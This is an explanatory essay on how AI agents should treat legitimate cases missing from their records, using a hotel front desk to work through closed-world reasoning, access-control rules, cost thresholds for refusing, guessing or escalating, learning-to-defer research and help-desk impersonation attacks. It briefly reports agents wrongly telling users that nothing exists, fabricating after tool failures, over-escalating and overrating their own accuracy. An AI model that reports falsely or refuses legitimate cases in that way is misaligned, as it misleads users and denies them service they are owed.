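# Refuse, guess or escalate: how AI agents should treat legitimate cases missing from their records

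## What it means for a case to be missing from the records

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that looks things up and takes actions for whoever deploys it. Many agents decide what to do by consulting records, meaning stored lists, database entries or written rules. These records have gaps, so an agent will eventually have to deal with someone who should be in the database but isn't. Database theorists, security engineers and researchers of public administration studied versions of this problem long before AI agents existed, and their answers conflict.

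Suppose an AI agent runs a hotel's front desk at night. A guest arrives with a confirmation email from a booking website, showing her name, tonight's date and a reference number, but the agent finds no booking for her in the hotel's reservation system. She is an *unregistered case*, which means a person, item or request that the agent's records do not contain or cover. The term applies whether or not she is legitimate. She may have paid for the room a month ago, or she may have forged the email.

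Hotels are already close to this. *Focus on Hospitality group launches Aila AI receptionist* (Corry, 2026) described a product that takes calls and processes reservations round the clock. AI has been slower to reach the front desk than the phone line. Columbia Gorge News reported a 2026 survey by Mews, which sells hotel software, in which 98 per cent of hoteliers had used AI in the previous six months but 59 per cent wanted the welcome and check-in to stay human-led.

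Human desk staff also meet guests whose bookings are missing from their records. The consumer advocate Christopher Elliott describes one case in *My hotel reservation disappeared*. Stephen Stein had booked a suite in Florida through Booking.com and gave the desk agent his confirmation number, but the agent had no reservation for him. With a family dinner 90 minutes away, his party took rooms at another hotel for $126 more. He spent over three hours trying to get the difference back, and got it only after Elliott's organisation stepped in. *Top hotel booking site problems revealed*, by the British consumer group Which?, gives a rough idea of how common this is. Of 4,600 members surveyed about booking sites, 7 per cent had had problems, and 13 per cent of those had arrived to find that the hotel had no record of them. That is about 40 people, or a little under one in a hundred of those surveyed.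 In many cases the manager honoured the booking anyway, but some guests found that the hotel had no room left.

The missing case can be a product or a request as well as a person. For example, a shop's returns agent might scan a kettle whose barcode isn't in the stock list. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a set of test problems about missing information, describes a request to put a piece of software into live use. The rule requires passed tests and an approval. The file shows that the tests passed but doesn't record whether approval was given or refused.

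### Why a lookup comes back empty

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) states that what a lookup returns determines the agent's evidence. An empty result can have at least five different causes, but it looks much the same in each case, and the remedy for one cause is often useless for another.

Sometimes nobody ever made the entry. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Travel Troubleshooter* printed a letter from a traveller who had booked a resort on the Hawaiian island of Kauai through Booking.com. A third company handled the reservation, which never came through. Someone at the resort said the same company had done this to another family days before. The traveller ended up $1,955 out of pocket. The remedy is to create the missing entry, which requires whoever took the booking to vouch for it. One of Elliott's readers got a room this way when the front desk called the agency and had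 it resend the booking. The Kauai case also shows why a hotel might hesitate over an honest guest. Her email proves at most that a website took her booking, and the hotel may never have agreed to anything.

In other cases the entry exists but the search misses it. The guest's husband may have booked in his name, or her email may give the website's booking number when the hotel uses its own. Software can hide such misses. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a given size. Searching for "vp" returned 28,417 records and searching for "vice_president" returned none, with no error message in either case. The agent only needs to search again, under another name or by date of arrival, but it must first recognise that the search may have failed. In 41 per cent of full runs on tasks of this kind, the models tested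 wrongly told the user that nothing existed.

A case can also be missing because the record is out of date, and then searching under every name in the family will not help. In Fortune's *The dirty little secret of online travel sites* (2011), a spokesperson for the booking site Orbitz said that availability could change too fast for a hotel's reservation system to keep up. Priceline, a competitor, said its customers could not have this problem because they received the hotel's own confirmation number. An agent facing an out-of-date record should check the source that has newer information or wait for the update.

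A record can also appear to be missing because the lookup failed. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Travel Troubleshooter* (2025) describes a guest who had prepaid for two nights. An employee told him that the hotel's confirmation system was down and that there was no record of his reservation. With the system down, the hotel could hardly have known whether there was a record. An empty result from a broken lookup is not evidence about the guest, and the remedy is to try again later or check by phone instead.

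An agent may not know that its records are incomplete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of software tools that agents use in biology, defines a *silent* failure as one where the call appears to succeed, the information falls short of what the task needs, and nothing adequately discloses the shortfall. Its example is a tool that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records. If a hotel's alphabetical arrivals list were cut off in the same way, a guest called Williams could be missing from it every night. Disclosure matters a good deal, since *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when told that their tool has failed.

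A gap in a rule is different, because there may be no fact to find. Suppose the hotel's rulebook tells the agent to check in guests who have reservations and to sell any free rooms to walk-ins at tonight's rate. Neither instruction fits a woman who has already paid a website for tonight, a case the rulebook's author did not think of. Further searching won't settle what she should get, so someone with authority has to decide, and preferably amend the rulebook afterwards. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on incomplete databases, makes the related point that it only makes sense to ask whether a database is complete where there is a definite set of right answers for it to hold. There is one for a person's place of birth, but not for Albert Einstein's hobbies, because playing the violin clearly counts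 as a hobby and going for a walk might or might not.

The agent usually cannot tell which of these causes it is facing. It can see that its evidence conflicts, because an email refers to a case that a search of the records does not find. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents abstain when they should, treats conflicting evidence separately from a broken tool. If a tool keeps failing, the agent should report the failure, but if the evidence is contradictory, it should point out the discrepancy and not take the disputed action.

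### The closed-world and open-world assumptions

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published 1978) sets out two ways to interpret a missing database entry. Under the *closed-world assumption*, a statement is false if the database gives no proof of it. Under the *open-world assumption*, the truth of such a statement is unknown. Reiter illustrates the closed-world assumption with an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. Anyone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse can conclude that the flight does not make that trip.

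The closed-world reading is attractive because it saves people from having to record negative facts. Reiter imagines four teachers, three students and a table that lists the four true teacher-student pairs out of twelve possible ones. If someone asks who does *not* teach student B, the open-world reading gives no names, because the table records only who does teach whom. To get an answer, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts too. The closed-world reading gives the natural answer, the two teachers who have no entry with B. Real databases need this shortcut far more, since a hotel, for example, cannot keep a list of everybody who has not booked.

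But the shortcut "presumes total knowledge about the domain", as Reiter says. He thought that most applications met this condition, which seems right for a timetable that the airline itself writes. Razniewski and colleagues accept the shortcut for a company's list of employees, or for a university where nobody becomes a student without formally signing up. Elsewhere they prefer the open-world reading, though they consider both extreme. Under a strict open-world reading, a database can never answer "no", while the closed-world reading treats every missing fact as false. Their sample entry for Marie Curie omits her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so a closed-world reader would conclude that she never won it.

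Razniewski and colleagues measure such gaps by *recall*, the number of true entries that a database holds divided by the number it would hold if it were complete. If 200 parties have valid bookings for tonight and the system contains 198 of them, recall is 99 per cent. That figure is of little use at the desk when a lookup comes back empty. The party could be one of the two missing from the system or could have no booking, and recall doesn't measure how many parties turn up without one.

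Most working databases are complete for some things and not for others. Logicians call this a *local* closed world, and the idea is central to ClosureBench. In the earlier example of a software request with no approval on file, the agent should deny the request if the list of approvals is complete, because no entry then means no approval. If the list is incomplete, the agent should ask, because the approval may exist somewhere else. The agent sees the same facts in both cases, so someone has to tell it whether the list is complete.

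The hotel's system is also a local closed world. It is presumably complete for the rooms in the building and close to complete for bookings that guests made directly with the hotel, but it is plainly incomplete for bookings through agencies. An empty lookup is therefore decent evidence against a guest who claims they booked on the hotel's own site yesterday, but weak evidence against the woman with the email. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a complete record as incomplete. The result is *over-escalation*, passing on a case that the agent should have settled itself. Five of the six models that Belardinelli and colleagues tested did this in more than a fifth of the cases where they should have denied a request, asking for information they did not need.

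### From "not found" to "not entitled"

An agent that refuses the guest has usually moved through four statements, perhaps without marking the steps:

1. The search returned nothing.
2. The system holds no booking for this guest.
3. No booking exists.
4. The guest has no right to a room.

An empty search shows that an entry is absent only if the search worked and used the right name. Inferring from the absent entry that the booking doesn't exist requires the closed-world assumption. The final step requires the premise that the hotel owes nothing to someone who paid an agency in good faith. A manager who honours such a booking rejects that premise, or at least doesn't think it worth enforcing late at night.

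Computer access control has separate names for some of these states. In XACML, a language for writing access rules published by the standards body OASIS, the component that evaluates the rules gives one of four answers: Permit, Deny, Not Applicable (no rule covers the request) or Indeterminate (the component could not reach an answer, for instance because it lacked information). A second component, the enforcer, then grants or blocks access. A "deny-biased" enforcer refuses on every answer except Permit, so a request that no rule covers and a request whose check failed get the same refusal as a prohibited one. A "permit-biased" enforcer allows access on every answer except Deny. For the basic enforcer, the standard does not define what happens on Not Applicable or Indeterminate.

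Information can disappear even earlier. When a rule calls for a fact about the person and the system cannot find one, XACML by default gives the rule an empty list. The rule's author has to switch on an option to get Indeterminate instead. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), the draft successor to XACML, keeps the four answers and still leaves whoever sets up the system to decide what a basic enforcer should do when no rule applies. Under XACML, even a deny-biased enforcer may consult another decision-maker or reformulate the request and try again.

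### Missing is not the same as forbidden

If the manager has barred a man for wrecking a room, there is no claim to dispute. The agent finds the ban under his name and turns him away. The ban could be a mistake, but a wrong entry is a different problem from a missing one.

AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* makes this distinction for users of Amazon's cloud-computing service, which follows *default-deny*, the rule that a system refuses whatever its records do not expressly permit. In the AWS example, a policy lets a user read account settings and forbids anything to do with reports. If the user tries to create a new policy, the service refuses because no rule mentions the action, which AWS calls an implicit deny. If the user asks for a report, the service refuses because a rule forbids it, which is an explicit deny. The two refusals look alike until an administrator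 adds a permission. Permission to create policies would remove the implicit deny, but permission to generate reports would change nothing, because the prohibition overrides it. The woman with the email is in the same position as the user trying to create a policy, because one new entry would fix the problem.

### Four responses and two errors

The agent can *refuse* the case, or it can make a *permissive guess*, treating the case as legitimate on its own estimate, without a check. It can also *escalate* the decision to a person with more information or authority, or offer *provisional service*, which gives the guest something now on terms that let the hotel confirm, limit or reverse the decision after a check. The agent makes a *false refusal* if it turns away a legitimate case, and a *false acceptance* if it serves a case it should have turned away.

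| Response | What the hotel's agent does | If her booking is genuine | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Tells her there is no reservation and gives her no room | False refusal | Correct |
| Guess | Gives her the room for the whole stay on the strength of the email | Correct | False acceptance |
| Escalate | Calls the duty manager while she waits | Correct if the manager believes her, otherwise a false refusal | Correct if the manager turns her away, otherwise a false acceptance |
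| Serve provisionally | Gives her one night against a hold on her card and checks with the agency in the morning | Correct, and the hotel releases the hold | False acceptance, but of one night, which the card may cover |

Escalation and provisional service both depend on circumstances the agent can't control. If the duty manager doesn't pick up, the guest is left standing in the lobby, which for her is little different from a refusal. If the hotel is full, the agent has no room to lend her for the night.

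People who favour different responses to her disagree mostly about three factual questions: whether wrongful refusals come to light, so that whoever runs the agent can correct them; whether an agent can tell when its records do not settle a case; and whether a human with the time and power to decide is available.

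## What refusing, accepting and escalating each cost

How much these three questions matter depends on what each mistake costs. Four quantities determine which response costs least in a given case. Let *p* be the probability that the case is legitimate, given everything the agent can see. Let *r* be the cost of a false refusal, *a* the cost of a false acceptance, and *h* the cost of human review, including the delay. "Accepting" here means the permissive guess, where the agent gives the guest the room without a check.

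For the woman with the email, suppose that *r* is $200 and *a* is $300. The $200 covers a more expensive room elsewhere and the trouble of getting her money back, both of which Stephen Stein faced when his Florida booking vanished. The $300 is what the hotel loses if it gives the room for the whole stay to someone who never pays. Both figures are invented, and different figures would change the results.

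### Refusing or accepting

Refusing costs nothing if she is an impostor and *r* if she is genuine, so on average it costs *pr*. Accepting costs nothing if she is genuine and *a* if she is not, so on average it costs (1 − *p*)*a*. Accepting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*a* < *pr*, which is the same as *p* > *a*/(*a* + *r*).

With the hotel's numbers, the threshold is 300/500, or 0.6. If the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she is genuine, refusing costs $140 on average and accepting costs $90, so it should give her the room. At 55 per cent it should refuse, even though she is more likely genuine than not, because the hotel loses more from a false acceptance than she loses from a false refusal.

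This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, which varies widely between jobs. Suppose that releasing faulty software costs a company $50,000 and holding back a good release costs $500. The threshold is then 0.99, and refusing whatever lacks a recorded approval is close to the right policy. A shop might lose $10 on a bad refund for the kettle and $40 of future trade if it turns away an honest customer. Its threshold is 0.2, so it should accept most returns that its stock list doesn't cover.

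### When review is worth its price

If we assume for now that the human reviewer is always right, escalating costs *h* whatever *p* is. It is the best response when *h* is below both *pr* and (1 − *p*)*a*, which means *p* is between *h*/*r* and 1 − *h*/*a*. If calling the duty manager costs $20, the agent should call for any guest whose *p* is between 0.10 and about 0.93. If the call costs $100, the range narrows to between 0.50 and about 0.67.

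| Chance she is genuine | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of accepting | Cheapest if review costs $20 | Cheapest if review costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $10 | $285 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.30 | $60 | $210 | Escalate | Refuse |
| 0.60 | $120 | $120 | Escalate | Escalate |
| 0.80 | $160 | $60 | Escalate | Accept |
| 0.95 | $190 | $15 | Accept | Accept |

Review is most valuable at the threshold of 0.6, where refusing and accepting both cost $120. If review costs more than $120, the agent should never escalate. In general, this ceiling is *ar*/(*a* + *r*), which is always less than the smaller of the two error costs. In the software example the ceiling is about $495, even though a bad release would cost $50,000. The agent can always avoid a bad release by refusing, so a review can save at most the $500 cost of a wrong refusal.

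The agent doesn't need an exact value of *p* to apply the rule. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* for the case where either error costs 1 and passing the case on costs 0.2. The rule is then to accept above 0.8, refuse below 0.2 and pass on everything in between, so the agent accepts whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. With review at $20, the hotel's agent only has to judge whether the guest's *p* is below 0.10, above 0.93 or in between.

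### Reviewers who make mistakes

A duty manager woken at midnight will sometimes turn away an honest guest or let in a forger. Let *e* be the probability that the reviewer decides wrongly, and assume it is the same for both kinds of guest. Escalating then costs

*h* + *e*[*pr* + (1 − *p*)*a*].

The second term is the average cost of the manager's own errors. If *e* is 0.1 and a call costs $20, the band in which the agent should call narrows from 0.10–0.93 to roughly 0.24–0.86. The ceiling on *h* also falls to (1 − 2*e*) times its old value, which makes it $96 here. A $100 call is no longer worth making for any guest, though it was for some when the manager made no errors. If *e* reaches 0.5, the manager's answers are no better than a coin toss and the ceiling is zero.

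### A busy reviewer costs more

So far *h* has been fixed, but it includes delay, which depends on how many other cases the agent escalates. In the simplest standard queue, cases arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in order. Handling times follow an exponential distribution with an average of five minutes, so the reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision, including waiting, is 1/(12 − arrivals per hour) hours. Nearly doubling arrivals, from 6 to 11 an hour, therefore makes this time six times as long, from 10 minutes to 60.

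If five minutes of the manager's time costs $4 and each minute until the decision costs the guest $1.60, then *h* is $20 at 6 arrivals an hour and $100 at 11. The table's two review columns could therefore describe the same manager on a quiet night and a busy one.

The rule and the queue also affect each other, because a higher *h* makes fewer cases worth escalating. A hotel chain might have one manager on call for all its desks, and unregistered guests whose values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With about 7 such guests an hour, the chain would settle at 6 escalations an hour, or five guests in six. With 66 an hour, it would settle at 11, or one in six, and the agents would decide the rest alone.

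Even this understates the delay from escalating, because a new case also holds up the cases behind it. In the same queue, one more case adds a total of 12/(12 − arrivals)² hours of delay. At 6 arrivals an hour, that is 20 minutes, half of which falls on other guests. At 11 arrivals an hour, it is 12 hours, only one of which falls on the new case's own guest. An agent that weighs only its own guest's expected wait against the expected harm from guessing will therefore escalate too often when the manager is busy.

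Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, prove that when several agents share one human, no ranking that scores each agent's case separately can be optimal, because which question the human should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Their alternative estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. On 864 artificial sets of three or four tasks, it cut total costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. They assume the human always answers correctly, so *e* is zero in the notation used here.

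Their model also lets the agent search again before asking, an option the simple comparison lacks. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the woman's booking is in the system under another name, and that each search would find it 60 per cent of the time if it were there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.17, and if that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 0.08. Since each search takes time, the agent should eventually stop searching and ask. Wang and colleagues note that an agent can also send the question, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

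### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The idea of assigning a cost to a third answer, besides yes and no, goes back to machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. C. K. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), assigns a cost to every outcome. A misreading costs more than a rejection, and a rejection costs more than a correct reading. The machine computes the expected cost of each possible reading and of rejecting, and picks the option with the lowest.

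When the machine "rejects" a cheque, it withholds its decision and sets the cheque aside for "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection", as Chow put it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Rejection in this sense is closer to escalation than to refusal. *Learning with Rejection*, a later paper in the same tradition, gives routing a phone call to a customer representative as an example of what a rejection may cost.

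The 1970 paper sets the cost of a correct reading at 0, an error at 1 and a rejection at *t*. The machine should reject whenever its best guess has a probability below 1 − *t*. With only two possible answers, the best guess is always at least 50 per cent likely to be right, so the machine never rejects anything if *t* exceeds one half. That limit is the same ceiling, *ar*/(*a* + *r*), with both errors costing 1.

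Chow also showed that rejection has diminishing returns. At threshold *t*, the next items set aside for inspection are those the machine would misread with probability *t*. Preventing one more error takes about two more inspections when *t* is near one half, but about twenty when *t* is 0.05, and the machine would have read the other nineteen items correctly. An operator who wants almost no errors from an agent will therefore need many reviewers.

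Chow's rule gives every rejected item the same penalty, however good the reviewer is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and called the result *learning to defer*. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the reviewer does equally well on every item. Their example is a program that detects skin cancer but is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass the doubtful cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting these melanomas, the program should decide itself, despite its uncertainty. The same applies if the reviewer is biased against some group of people. In their experiments, deferring in this way could make the whole system more accurate and less biased, though they simulated the human decisions because real ones were hard to obtain.

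In the hotel, *e* therefore varies from case to case. A manager who can log in to the booking website will almost always settle the woman's case correctly. If the manager can see only her email and the same empty search result, they have little advantage over the agent, and calling them mostly adds delay.

According to Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), a program should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right, provided all errors are equally bad and asking carries no penalty. A penalty for each question can be added. Training a program to follow this rule is difficult because it has to learn the expert's strengths from past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag supplied a training objective that provably leads to the best rule if the program minimises it fully, which earlier work had not managed for problems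 with more than two answers. They also showed why training the program first and adding the deferral rule afterwards can fail. A program of limited capacity may learn to handle cases that the expert already gets right instead of those the expert gets wrong.

### Bayesian self-escalation

In all this work the machine decides once whether to pass a case on. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, asks when an agent should do so partway through a task. A small language model begins an answer. After each step it updates the probability that its finished answer will be right, and it can hand over to a larger model at any point. At the final step it should hand over if that probability is below

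*q* − *γ*/*L*,

where *q* is the larger model's chance of being right, *γ* the cost of handing over and *L* the cost of a wrong answer. With *q* at 0.9 and a handover costing 15 per cent as much as an error, the threshold is 0.75. The formula combines Chow's price for passing a case on with the comparison that Mozannar and Sontag make between the program and the expert. Before the final step the choice is harder, because one more step might bring evidence that settles the matter without a handover.

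Shaikh proved that the best policy has a threshold at every step, below which the model should hand over. The proof assumes that the signals from successive steps are independent once the eventual outcome is fixed, which Shaikh acknowledges is false for real language models. A second theorem limits the extra cost caused by errors in the estimated probability. If the threshold is set where finishing alone and handing over at once cost the small model the same, the extra cost is at most the average error times *L*, the cost of a wrong answer. An average error of 0.1 therefore adds at most a tenth of the cost of a wrong answer.

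The full policy, with thresholds that change from step to step, has run only in simulation. On 40,000 artificial queries, it reached 96 per cent accuracy while escalating 40 per cent of them. In a further simulation, Shaikh made a growing share of the wrong answers look confident. When that share reached 30 per cent, a threshold policy's accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, and the model escalated less often.

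A small test on real models used a single fixed threshold, so it did not test changing thresholds. On 257 programming tasks, handing over midway through an answer reached 75 per cent accuracy with 30 per cent less computation than waiting for each answer to finish before deciding. The helper was a larger model, not a person. It failed 19 per cent of all the tasks, but 44 per cent of those that the small model had failed. Human reviewers may also find the agent's hard cases hard, so an operator should measure *e* on the cases that reach the reviewer rather than on a general sample.

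### What the arithmetic leaves open

The formulas require *p*, which an agent can usually only estimate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are unavailable in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. An error in *p* can be expensive. Suppose that review costs $20 and the agent estimates the woman's chance of being genuine at 0.95 when it is really 0.80. The agent gives her the room, at an average cost of $60, instead of calling the manager for $20.

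In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured how language models make this choice. They gave eight models, all older than today's best, decisions that people had already made or whose outcomes were on file. One set concerned whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated how accurate a prediction had to be before a model would act on it more often than not. The threshold was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and about 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 per cent of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

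Stating the costs helped somewhat. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, and let it reason for longer, the share of its choices that minimised cost rose from 65 to 87 per cent. They then trained another model to work through the cost calculation, and it chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not trained on. But its prompt included the prediction's likely accuracy. Without that figure, the model made up its own and its score fell to about 84 per cent. It could do the calculation easily but struggled to find a trustworthy *p*. The value of *p* can also change, since impostors who learn that an email gets them a room will send more emails.

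The other gap arises because the hotel configures the agent but the woman bears most of *r*. The hotel bears *a* and the manager's share of *h*. If it counts none of her loss, refusing costs it nothing, so calling the manager about a missing booking is never worthwhile, however strong the guest's claim. If it instead counts $50 for the future business it might lose, its threshold for accepting rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. With review at $20, it calls the manager only if *p* is above 0.40, whereas the full costs would justify a call from 0.10 upwards. A guest with a 30 per cent chance of being genuine is therefore refused without a review. This saves the hotel money, although the refusal costs $60 on average and the review would have cost $20. If the hotel had to compensate guests it wrongly refused, its own *r* would return to $200 and the original thresholds would be in its interest too.

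## The case for refusing what is not on record

Engineers who built early shared computers defended default-deny as a way to keep the systems safe when their designers made mistakes. That is a better defence than saving money at the guest's expense, which is how refusal can look in the hotel's accounts.

### Fail-safe defaults

Multics was a computer system that many people used at once to store files that others might want to read. In *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, Saltzer (1974) set out five principles behind its protection, the first of which was to base protection on permission rather than exclusion. Each file had a list of the users who could open it. When a user's program tried to open a file, the system checked the list and refused if it found no matching name. In 1975 Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named the principle *fail-safe defaults* and credited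 it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier.

Saltzer starts from the fact that the designers of a large system will fail to think some things through. A file that everybody overlooked stays closed if the system refuses by default, but is open to anyone if it permits by default. A designer who works from exclusions also has to foresee every way in which access could do harm, which is an endless task, whereas one who works from permissions only has to find out what each user needs. The hotel would have the same trouble if it tried to list in its rulebook every false story that the agent should turn away.

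Saltzer then considers mistakes in the protection itself. Suppose an administrator misspells a name on a list of permitted users. Someone who should get in is locked out and complains. The same mistake on a list of banned users lets in someone who should stay out, and that person has no reason to report it. Saltzer calls the wrongful refusal "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected", while the wrongful permission may go unnoticed.

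An error keeps costing money until somebody corrects it, so it matters how quickly the hotel notices. Suppose a fault in the link to a booking website loses two bookings a night, and each false refusal costs $200, as before. If the hotel finds the fault after two nights, the total is $800. Now suppose a different fault lets in one impostor a night, at $300 each, and nobody notices for sixty nights. That fault costs $18,000. The fault that refuses guests costs less only because the hotel found it so soon. If it had also gone unnoticed for sixty nights, it would have cost $24,000.

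So a good part of the case for default-deny assumes that wrongful refusals come to light early. On Multics they probably did. A researcher who couldn't open a file knew that it existed, would need it again the next day, and could ask the project's administrator about it. The system even relied on such complaints. Multics at first warned users who added a nonexistent person to a list, which would have caught many misspellings immediately, but its designers dropped the warning because it revealed who was a registered user. After that, a misspelling could easily go unnoticed until the system refused somebody.

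The premise is weaker at a hotel front desk. The woman with the email knows that the hotel has refused her, but she goes to another hotel, and the log records that an agent correctly turned away a guest without a booking. The premise is even harder to defend for households refused food rations in the Indian state of Jharkhand.

### Impostors who adapt

A second argument for default-deny doesn't depend on early notice. The cost comparison mostly treated *p*, the probability that a guest is genuine, as fixed, but *p* falls if an agent's guesses attract impostors.

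Suppose a hotel chain meets 70 genuine unregistered guests a month, and each false refusal still costs $200 and each false acceptance $300. If its agents can't tell genuine guests from impostors, the cheaper policy depends on the number of impostors.

| Impostors a month | Share of unregistered guests who are genuine | Monthly cost of accepting everyone | Monthly cost of refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
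| 30 | 70 per cent | $9,000 | $14,000 |
| 60 | 54 per cent | $18,000 | $14,000 |
| 140 | 33 per cent | $42,000 | $14,000 |

A chain that starts in the top row and calculates case by case will accept everyone. If word gets round, more impostors arrive, and the chain moves down the table and switches to refusing. The impostors then give up, nearly all the remaining unregistered guests are genuine, and the calculation favours accepting again. Defenders of default-deny conclude that the chain has to choose one policy and stick to it, taking into account the impostors each policy would attract and not just those turning up this month.

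How many people would come with forged emails depends on what they stand to gain. If a forged email costs $15 in effort and risk and the room is worth $150, forgery is profitable whenever it works more than one time in ten. The chain could accept a random tenth of these guests without making forgery profitable, but few people would defend choosing at random which guests get the rooms they have already paid for.

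This argument doesn't always favour refusal. Refusing costs the 70 genuine guests $14,000 every month even if there are no impostors, and accepting is cheaper unless at least 47 impostors appear each month. Few people are likely to forge a booking for one night in one town. More people are likely to try to get a password by deception, since they can ask for it by phone from anywhere and may use it to extort millions.

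Another of Saltzer's principles explains why guessing is vulnerable. He wrote that a protection mechanism should depend on something easier to protect, such as a key or a password, rather than on attackers' ignorance. A permissive guess works only while impostors don't know which details convince the agent, and they can find out by trying. Repeated attempts help them even if they learn nothing. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a forger, it has a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one over a hundred independent attempts.

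### Impersonation at service desks

Impostors have done serious damage by calling IT service desks, which reset passwords for employees locked out of their accounts. The company has a record of the person the caller claims to be, but no proof that the caller is that person.

Attackers entered the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) on 17 April 2025. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the company's chairman, Archie Norman, attributed this to "sophisticated impersonation". The attackers posed as a particular person whose details they had, and their entry partly involved another company. M&S discovered them two days later, which is fairly quick for a wrongful permission but was too late to prevent the damage. The company shut down systems to contain the attack, lost about £10 million of profit each week its online shop was closed,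 and expected to spend months rebuilding. Norman estimated the total lost profit at £300 million before insurance.

M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show £131.3 million of costs from the incident and £100 million from insurers. Adjusted profit before tax, which includes the insurance money but excludes those costs, fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million. Without the insurance money it would have fallen by about £310 million, close to Norman's estimate, although other things also affect a year's profit.

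The food retailer Co-op suffered an attack in the same month, and Co-op (2026) estimated that restricting its systems in response cost it £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit. Krebs (2025), in *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*, reported that the attacks on M&S, Co-op and the department store Harrods had links to Scattered Spider, a loose criminal group that often poses as employees or contractors to get access from help desks. The group's habits don't prove that a help desk let it into any of these companies. The M&S case is better evidence because the company's chairman described impersonation.

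In July 2025 the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in Britain, arrested four people over the three attacks. In July 2026 the agency announced that a court had sentenced two leading members of Scattered Spider to five and a half years each for a separate attack on Transport for London in 2024. The agency did not mention any charges over the retail attacks in that announcement.

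The service desk's role is much clearer in the case of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, though the parties dispute who was to blame. Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack* reported that an attack in August 2023 cost Clorox at least $49 million and caused months of disruption. In July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its service desk, alleging that Cognizant's staff had given an impostor login credentials without checking who was calling. Clorox said in its complaint that it had supplied "straight-forward procedures" for such checks, according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit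 Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

In March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the $380 million suit go ahead, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a commentary by the law firm Hunton, notes that the court considered password handling a critical security function rather than low-level administration, and that failures there were enough to support a claim of gross negligence. The court has not yet decided whether Clorox's account is true.

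If the account is true, Clorox already had a default-deny rule, under which nobody got a new password without passing a check, but the staff made permissive guesses anyway. That supports the rule but also shows how little it achieves if the people at the desk can ignore it. The M&S case supports the argument less well, because an impostor who has an employee's details may pass a check against the records, in which case refusing everyone who fails the check would not have helped.

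The size of these losses explains why security engineers demand so much certainty. Suppose only one wrongful password reset in a thousand leads to a loss like Clorox's $49 million. Each wrongful reset then costs $49,000 on average. Suppose also that an honest employee who is refused loses half a day's work, worth $200. Granting the reset on a guess is then cheaper than refusing only when the caller is more than about 99.6 per cent likely to be genuine. Few phone calls could justify that much confidence without a check.

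Norman gave MPs a reason to think that attackers do adapt. He said that a company that has suffered one attack is more likely to suffer another, partly because it attracts attention and people see what happened. This is one chairman's tentative opinion about cyber-attacks in general. He also pointed out that some 50,000 people work on M&S's systems and that an attacker needs to be lucky with only one of them.

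These cases are also evidence against treating escalation as safe, because humans were the ones deceived. If a hotel agent calls the duty manager, the impostor can try to persuade the manager too. The reviewer's error rate, *e* in the cost formula, is probably higher with a practised impostor than with an ordinary confused guest.

False acceptances can also hurt the customers whom critics of default-deny want to protect. The attack on Transport for London, however it began, harmed people with legitimate claims. It delayed refunds, closed applications for children's travel photocards, and disrupted concessionary travel cards and a booking service for vulnerable passengers.

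### Agents that read what strangers write

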